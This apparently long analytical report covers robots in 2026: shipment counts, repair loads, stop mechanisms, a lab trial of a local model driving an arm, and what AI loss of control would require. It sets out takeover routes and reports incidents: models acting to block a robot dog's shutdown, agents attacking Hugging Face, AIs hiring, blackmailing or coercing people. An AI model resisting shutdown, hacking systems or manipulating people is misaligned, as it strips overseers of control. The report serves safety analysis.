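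The counts differ partly because they use different definitions. The federation's 7,000 covers only robots for professional use that are taller than 140 cm. This excludes the Unitree G1, which is about 130 cm tall and one of the most common humanoids in research. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* adds that the federation excludes consumer and military robots but allows robots without legs. The two highest counts come from the Chinese industry, which has a reason to prefer large numbers. Even so, all the counts for 2026 are in the tens of thousands.

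Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research (2026) put manufacturing at 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and warehousing and logistics at 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60%. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that greet or guide visitors. IT之家 reports that the maker AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids per plant. American companies ship far fewer robots. According to Omdia, Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025.

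According to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*, Unitree aimed to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026, and UBTech plans to deliver over 10,000 industrial ones across 2026 and 2027. XPeng intends to try out its first mass-produced robots in its own shops in early 2027 before selling any to other businesses. Judging by its market share, Unitree had probably passed the lower end of its target by September. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports AgiBot's claim to have built 20,000 robots by then, which fits the shipment counts. AgiBot shipped over 5,000 robots in 2025 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026, and its 28.8% share of the third-quarter market implies about 4,600 more, for a total of about 19,300.

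Forecasts have been less reliable. Bank of America expected 90,000 shipments in 2026, but there had been 38,000 by the end of September. Reaching 90,000 would take 52,000 in the last quarter, over three times the previous quarter's total. Counterpoint's forecast of over 50,000 for the year looks much more realistic. For 2030, IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 and Bank of America 1.2 million.

### Charging, repair and spare parts

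After delivery, a robot still needs power, spare parts, repairs, calibration and someone to reset it after a fault. Some of this is easy to automate. Vacuum cleaners already drive back to their chargers, and Apple's AMP1 worked out the position of its own camera. Replacing a broken motor is much harder, because robots are still poor at the precise handling it requires and the new motor has to be supplied.

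UBTech publishes some figures for its new factory humanoid, the Walker S3, which 聯合新聞網 lists. The robot works for up to eight hours at a time, its batteries can be swapped in 30 seconds, and quick-release arms and hands cut repair time by 76%. These are the maker's claims about a robot it had only just launched. If they hold, the share of time the robot is available would rise. With an average of T hours between faults and R hours per repair, that share is

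T / (T + R)

Suppose a robot runs for eight hours between breakdowns and each repair takes an hour. The robot is available 89% of the time, and cutting the repair time by 76% raises this to 97%. The faulty arm still needs repair, though, and the owner needs spare arms in the meantime.

The work grows with the fleet. If 1,000 robots each run eight hours a day and break down once every 500 hours, technicians have to deal with

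1,000 × 8 / 500 = 16 breakdowns a day

The 500-hour figure is hypothetical, because makers rarely publish failure rates. The International Federation of Robotics lists high maintenance costs among the obstacles to wider use of humanoids and notes that many applications still need a remote operator. For now, a fleet of humanoids without people to maintain and operate it would quickly have fewer working robots.

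### Ways to stop a robot

| Method | What it relies on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to stop | The model's obedience | The model may misunderstand or ignore it |
| Limits on speed, force and range | Software or hardware that the model can't change | Misses whatever it doesn't check |
| Protective stop | The robot's own controller and sensors | Often comes after contact |
| Fence with a switch on the gate | Wiring that halts the robot when the gate opens | Suits only robots that stay in one place |
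| Emergency stop button | Wiring to the motors, and a person nearby | Someone has to notice the danger |
| Power cut | Access to the plug or battery | A robot on battery keeps going when the building loses power |
| Network cut | A model that runs somewhere else | Programs and models on the robot keep running |

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, divides a robot system into four layers, from top to bottom: cloud services, decision-making models, operating system and communication software, and sensors and motors. It describes the bottom layer as the last line of defence. Checks on a model's text can't replace that layer, because they would miss cases like the wet cloth on the power strip.

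On an ordinary industrial arm, the emergency stop belongs to this bottom layer. Pressing the button cuts power to the motors, either at once or after braking, through a safety circuit that doesn't depend on the language model. Brakes in the joints then hold the arm up, and the button stays down until someone releases it by hand. The protective stop also triggers independently of the model, but AMP1's recovery function let the model clear it. A stop command isn't independent if it passes through software the model can edit. This matters because models have sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown of a robot dog.

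Cutting the power is less safe for robots that balance or fly than for robot arms. A humanoid falls over and may hit someone, and a drone drops. Crouching or landing first is safer but needs the robot's controller to keep working, so the safest way to stop these machines relies on more software than stopping an arm does.

Whether a robot stops when it loses its network link depends on where its commands come from. A robot arm that waits for each target from a model in the cloud finishes its last movement and stops. A drone that already carries a program for following a person can continue, unless its designers made it land when the signal drops.

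### Machine-safety rules

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The current edition, from 2025, includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that share space with people. As Feng and colleagues explain, that document set limits on force, pressure and energy according to what a human body can bear. These limits apply whatever program runs the arm, so they remain useful when the program is a language model.

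The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an emergency stop on most machines, as a backup to other safeguards. It also prohibits control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The movement space is fairly easy to define for an arm on a table, but the task is harder to define when a robot is connected to a general-purpose model, because people connect the two so that the robot can attempt whatever they type.

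### A local model on a UR3e arm

*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, September 2026) shows how several guards work together when the model doesn't depend on any company's servers. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on one workstation at Ghent University. The model wrote and ran code to operate a UR3e, a small industrial arm with a camera on its wrist.

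The researchers gave the model written procedures for three basic jobs: stacking two cups, putting a cylinder in a round hole and putting a ring on a rod. It then attempted nine variations with different colours, sizes and shapes, five times each. It succeeded without help in 30 of 45 trials. It did best with cups, at 20 of 25, and worst with a triangular block, which it put in the right hole once in five attempts. Trials took from 3.4 to 67.5 minutes.

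All the model's commands passed through a separate program that the model could not modify. This program moved any target outside a permitted box back inside it and capped the speed and the force of the gripper. It also started with the motors locked, but this was a weak safeguard because the model could unlock them with one of its nine available operations.

The program checked only the point between the gripper's fingertips. In two trials, the model misidentified a standing block as lying on its side and turned the gripper by 90 degrees in mid-air. The fingertips stayed inside the box both times, but in one trial the body of the gripper swung towards the arm, and an operator pressed the emergency stop. In the other, it swung into the table, and the arm's protective stop ended the trial. In another trial, the model misidentified the rectangular hole as the square one and pushed a cube against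 it harder and harder until the arm stopped itself.

The trials took 15.8 hours and included seven protective stops, one emergency stop and six cases in which someone had to pick up or straighten an object. That is one intervention about every 68 minutes. When the researchers moved the objects and had the model repeat 17 successful trials in the same session, it needed less help, finishing 16 without intervention, and took about half as long.

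### Whether people can always unplug a robot

People could shut down the arm in Ghent. It stood on a fixed table with an operator nearby, and the model ran on a single computer that anyone in the room could switch off. Mobile robots can't be unplugged while they work, but their batteries limit how long they can run. If UBTech's figure is right, a Walker S3 that can't recharge or get a new battery stops within about eight hours. People who control the chargers can therefore stop these robots, though it may take hours.

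A large fleet that shares one model is harder to manage because its robots can all fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of a fault on any day. If the faults are independent, about ten robots fail per day, and more than 20 fail only about once every two years. Now suppose the faults come from shared updates instead, and a bad update makes all 1,000 robots fail on an average of one day in a hundred. The average is still ten failures per day, but staff who can cope with ten stopped robots may not be able to reach 1,000 in time.

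Robots that share a model can also be easier to shut down. The company that serves the model can cut off every robot that needs new commands from the cloud, much faster than people could switch off each robot by hand. This works only if the company notices the problem and still controls its servers, and if the robots stop safely when the commands end.

Shutting robots down is also disruptive once people depend on them. IT之家 reports that pharmacies using robots from the Chinese company Galbot have moved from a trial to daily operation. Switching off a pharmacy robot is physically easy, but if no pharmacist is there to take over, customers may go without medicine. An owner who isn't sure that anything is wrong will hesitate, and each false alarm does more harm as robots take over more jobs. Keeping staff who can do the work by hand makes it easier to decide to shut the robots down.

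A robot controlled by a locally run model can't be switched off centrally. Disconnecting the laboratory in Ghent from the internet wouldn't stop the arm, though anyone standing beside it still could. If someone runs such a model in private and wants the robot to continue, other people have to find the machine and get into the building before they can stop it.

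## What loss of control would require in the physical world

If one robot arm keeps running in a locked building, someone can eventually break in and switch it off. Losing control of AI systems on a large scale would take much more than that. Four things would have to be true:

- Capability (C): the systems can get the necessary physical work done, either with machines or through people.
- Disposition (D): they act against the wishes of the people who operate them.
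- Access (A): they can command enough machines or people.
- Failed shutdown (F): nobody stops them in time.

The probability of all four together is

P(C) × P(D | C) × P(A | C, D) × P(F | C, D, A)

where the bar means "given that". With invented values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the result is 1.5%. If better robots made capability certain, it would double to 3%. It could rise further if access grew too, which is likely, because companies connect more machines to models that work well. But a model doesn't become more likely to defy its operators because it has a better gripper.

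Robot tests inform some of these premises much better than others:

| Premise | What robot tests can show | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Whether a model can do a certain job with a certain machine | Whether it could get people to do the job |
| Disposition | Little, apart from rare tests such as the shutdown trials with a robot dog | How the model acts outside tests |
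| Access | How much preparation a model needs to operate an unfamiliar machine | Which machines people connect, and how well they secure them |
| Failed shutdown | Whether a stop works on one machine | Whether people notice the problem, agree to act and reach every machine |

Good robotics alone is therefore weak evidence that loss of control is likely. The warehouse arms that pick over 99% of items correctly are among the most reliable robots in use, but they stand in a fenced area and can do little except pick.

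How much physical work is "necessary" depends on how long the systems have to last without willing help. For a week, they need electricity that power plants already supply. For ten years, they also need spare parts, new chips and someone or something to install them. There are three main ways they might get this work done:

| Route | Robotic skill needed | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
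| Acting through computers and people | Almost none | Agents have hired staff and attacked real organisations | People can refuse, and the agents that hired staff had a company behind them |
| Taking over existing machines | Operating robots built for other purposes | Models have quickly learned to use unfamiliar arms and a robot dog | Few robots are connected to models, and people maintain them |
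| Running power, chip and robot production without people | Nearly all industrial work, including repairs | Fast progress with robot arms and rising output of humanoids | Every major industry still stops without people |

### Acting through computers and people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its online supplement *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* answers the objection that software can't do much without a body. An AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. For tasks that can't be done from a computer, it can pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison.

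There are some early examples of language models organising or influencing people. Language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model accidentally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. And when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users demanded it back. This last case is more relevant to shutdown than to physical work, because people who are attached to a system may resist switching it off.

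These examples required much less of people than keeping a data centre running would. Going to a parade takes an evening, and nobody there had to keep working for months. The comparison with crime bosses is also imperfect, because many of them built their organisations before they went to prison, and an AI would have to start without one. But it does support the main point, that someone who can't be present can still get physical work done by giving orders.

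How well this works depends partly on how persuasive AI is. In their September 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeat a prediction that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, that limits AI's ability to trick people, but not its ability to hire them for ordinary work. As far as a technician can tell, repairing a generator for a fair wage isn't against their interests, and they may not know who is paying them.

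Money and legal identity are probably bigger obstacles. The agent that runs the San Francisco shop could hire people because Andon Labs signed the lease and guaranteed the pay. Secrecy is another. If each of *n* helpers independently has a probability *q* of noticing something wrong and reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each helper independently has a 1% chance of leaking the plan, the chance that none of them does is 90% for ten helpers, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. A plan that needs a thousand helpers is therefore very likely to leak, unless the helpers see only small, ordinary-looking parts of it.

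Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Current evidence can't show whether they are right. GPT-5's work in Ginkgo's laboratory required trained staff and an automated facility, but GPT-5 is far from superintelligent. Scores on robot benchmarks hardly matter, because the assistants would do the physical work.

Loss of control may not require superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could outnumber humans and gain more resources than people have, which would give them the advantage if they worked together. They would need a great deal of computing power and would have to coordinate without anyone stopping them.

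Poor robotics makes AI systems depend on people, but it can't rule out loss of control. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson write that digital AI "acts on the physical world only through human hands". This is slightly overstated, because software also runs machines. Even if it were exactly true, it would not make digital AI safe, since there are billions of people and many can be hired. The danger would then depend on whether those people know what they are helping with and whether they can refuse.

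### Taking over existing machines

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that a sufficiently capable AI could get control of robots by hacking them or deceiving the people in charge of them. It might not need to do either, because companies may give their AI systems control of robot fleets. The longer AI takes to become that capable, the more robots there will be.

In recent tests, models have connected to an unfamiliar robot dog within minutes and calibrated a robot arm's camera by themselves, so a model that gained access to a robot would not necessarily need the owner's help. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can break into computer systems that nobody authorised them to enter.

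Getting access to a useful number of robots is harder, because most industrial robots only repeat one program and few humanoids do factory work. An attacker would also have to deal with different makers' software.

Fleets that share a cloud service are the main exception, because someone who takes over the service can command all the robots at once. The service also makes the robots easier to shut down, but only while the right people control it.

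Causing damage or keeping people out of a building takes much less skill than running a chip factory. A few thousand robots could be dangerous for a while and still be far too few to keep themselves supplied. If people could wait until the robots' batteries ran out or their parts wore out, they would probably regain control, though perhaps only after serious harm.

### Industry without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed forecasting "self-sufficient AI" instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define in many ways. She defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots it runs on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

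To keep running, the systems would have to repair and eventually replace the equipment that powers their chips. To grow, they could at first fit more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient. After that they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build buildings and power plants. Over longer periods they would also have to find new sources of materials and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

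Cotra argues that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop working too. But she thinks it is plausible that AI systems could take over the world while people still did key physical tasks for them, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people. Loss of control therefore does not require self-sufficiency, and she warns against waiting for AI systems to reach it before putting safeguards in place.

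In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of an industry into stages. If Y(H, M) is what the industry produces with its human workers H and its machines M, and 0 means that one of them is missing, the stages are:

- Adequacy: Y(0, M) > 0. The machines can produce something without people.
- Parity: Y(0, M) > Y(H, 0). Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
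- Supremacy: Y(0, M) > Y(H, M). The industry would produce more without people.

No major industry has reached adequacy. Modern farms, for example, depend on machines for well over 90% of their yield but would still produce nothing without people. Cotra thinks AI research might be close to adequacy. For the production of AI, including chips and power, she expects the remaining work to be mainly deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots and other machines for it to operate. She adds that nobody may notice when an industry reaches adequacy, because no company would hand it over to machines that can barely run it.

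### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon self-sufficient AI will exist. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

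Lee argues mainly from machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the discussion, he saw delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long the remaining cases would take. Once a humanoid prototype matches a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more cheap, durable robots.

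Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) supports this view with evidence that crude hardware can do skilled work if something competent controls it. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple hooks that have no sense of touch. But 1X's NEO was slow at simple chores even with a person controlling it. Testing more robots with human operators would help settle the question, because if a person can't do a job through the robot, a better model may not be able to either.

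Production figures allow a rough check of the ten-year view. Suppose makers produce 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint forecasts, and double their output every year. The total after *n* years is

50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which passes ten million in 2033 and 100 million in 2036. Numbers alone therefore don't rule out Cotra's forecast. IDC's forecast for 2030 is 510,000 humanoids, though, and annual doubling would give 800,000.

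The calculation also includes broken robots. If each robot lasted a year, about half would still be working, which would delay each date by about a year. If each lasted only a week, as in one of Lee's examples, the delay would be about seven years. Durability therefore matters much less once robots last for years. Robots that lasted only a week would also be too expensive for anyone to order in such numbers.

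Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories, because thousands of people know settings and fixes that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that future systems may be good enough at trial and error to rediscover it. The cube-stacking and mahjong tests support her a little, since models learned from their failures. But the models could easily try again in those tests, while a mistake in a chip factory can ruin expensive material.

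Robots also have to work within their own limits, and Leet and colleagues found that current models often fail to find a strategy that suits the robot they are operating. A technician in an unfamiliar crawl space constantly has to find ways to work that suit their own body.

### How fast robot production could grow

Some researchers expect physical production to grow extremely fast once AI can do all human work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued for this in their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then self-reproducing machines take over the work, and finally factories build products atom by atom.

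Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated the speed for robots alone, without any new technology. His method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. For a single industry, the idea comes down to

g = s (1 − a) / k − d

- g is the growth rate per year.
- s is the share of net output that goes into new machines and buildings.
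- a is the share of output that production itself uses up as materials and parts.
- k is the value of the machines and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output.
- d is the share of them that wears out each year.

With invented values of a = 0.5, k = 0.8 and d = 0.1, if people consume four-fifths of net output (s = 0.2), growth is 2.5% a year and output doubles in 28 years. If everything goes into new machines (s = 1), growth is 52.5% a year and output doubles in 1.3 years. Reinvesting that much would be pointless today because nobody would be available to staff the new factories, but if robots did the work, factories could build their own workers.

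Binder did the full calculation for 402 American industries, using 2017 data. He found that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years including construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of the total. If half of output went to people instead of growth, doubling would take 20 months.

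Starting from today's economy would be slower. In his model, total production takes several years to double and electricity takes about four, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

All of this depends on AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems aren't close. His example of a robot's cost also assumes human speed. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself after

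30,000 / 30 = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks

At a tenth of human speed, the lower end of what Rivière and Denain found, it would take 60 weeks, not counting repairs. That could still be profitable, but only if the robot lasts long enough.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for output doubling every week. Growth that fast could not last long, because it would multiply output by about a million in twenty weeks and soon run into limits on energy and materials.

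Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects strong pressure to build such an economy, because whoever builds one first gains a large economic and military advantage. In his interview with Rodriguez, he describes superintelligences in a data centre controlling robots as they weld and build. As an intermediate step, the superintelligences might coach unskilled workers by phone. He expects an AI takeover and human extinction by default, because AI could pursue its goals better without people, but he puts the chance of a better future at roughly 25 to 30%.

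Robots that build more robots on their owners' orders are still under control, but fast growth on this scale would give AI systems access to far more machines. If those systems later acted against their operators, people would have much less time to react than they do with today's few thousand factory humanoids.

Lee, the sceptic, agrees with Kokotajlo about the intermediate step. He thinks AI could in theory run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he doubts they would put up with it.

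### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this picture even for AI much more capable than today's. They argue that a new capability changes society only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each of these stages has its own speed limit. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs of not replacing it are enormous. They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

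They don't expect AI progress to stall, though they are often misread that way, and they write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. The rapid rise in robot scores between July and October 2026 therefore isn't evidence against it. A better test is how many robots do useful work and how often people have to help them, and those figures are still low.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan says one reason for the delay is that AI can often learn to handle unusual cases only by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time. This seems even more true of robots, because their mistakes can break things and hurt people.

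Cotra expects a shorter delay within the AI industry, at most a couple of years once the capability exists. AI companies are already automating their own research, face little regulation compared with industries that serve consumers, and can take over suppliers that move too slowly. This is plausible for research and chip design but less convincing for power plants and mines, which need permits and are often far from any AI company. Binder accepts that adoption takes time but thinks this can only postpone an industrial explosion, because if one country bans the robots, another will get rich from them.

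The 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the inference that AI will stay as easy to control as earlier technologies if its effects are gradual at first. That objection is fair, because a slow start is compatible with many outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety is separate from their case for slow adoption. They write that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The incidents of July 2026 are evidence against that. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which also weakens the claim that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than during development. Slow adoption would give people more time to deal with robots, but it offers little protection from agents that can already act through computers.

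### The leverage of human labour

As long as AI systems depend on human workers, those workers can in principle stop them by refusing to work. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks an AI running a whole society through people would also need tens of millions of them. The work is spread around the world, and some of it has to be done on site, such as at a mine in Chile.

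In practice, most of these people couldn't use their leverage. A power plant worker who stops supplying a data centre may also cut off a hospital. Workers would have to know that something was wrong, agree on what to do and accept the consequences. The people who could most easily use their leverage are probably those whose work mainly supports AI, such as data-centre technicians and engineers in chip factories.

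As robots improve, people could lose most of their leverage well before machines can do every task. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. If that remainder is essential, people could still halt production by leaving as a group, but fewer of them would have to be paid, deceived or threatened to keep it going. Cotra thinks that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

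Fast growth and human leverage can also exist together for a while. Binder points out that if people still have to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. At one doubling a year, that takes

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 years

During that time the economy would look almost fully automated, yet it would still depend on people.

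The same change could weaken people's influence over their own governments. Governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live on oil income can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every state in that position. This report doesn't count that as loss of control, because power would move to other humans. But citizens who had lost their influence would find it harder to make a government switch off a dangerous system.

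### What developers' thresholds cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that set thresholds at which a model's capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The 2025 editions all had thresholds for help with chemical or biological weapons and for automating AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had thresholds for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind's framework addressed models that could undermine human control. None of them had a threshold for operating robots. The companies revise these documents often, so later editions may differ.

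Leaving out robots makes some sense if the main near-term danger is AI that acts through computers and people, since cyberattacks and AI research matter more than robots in that case. It makes less sense as models learn to operate machines that people have connected for other reasons. Berman and colleagues note that even modest gains with a robot arm matter for safety, because laboratories and light industry could already use a model-driven arm. They call for better ways to limit a model's physical access, so that it can move some objects but not others. The guard program on the arm in Ghent limited where the gripper could go, but not which objects it could touch.

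A threshold for physical capability would have to apply to a model with good tools, because testing the model alone would underestimate what it can do. Even then, the threshold would not measure self-sufficiency, which depends on how many robots exist and how many jobs people still do, not on any single model. Cotra suggests mapping the whole chain of AI production, counting the people it needs, and tracking how that number changes. A company could do this for its own data centres, but mapping mines, power plants and chip factories would probably require a government or an industry body.
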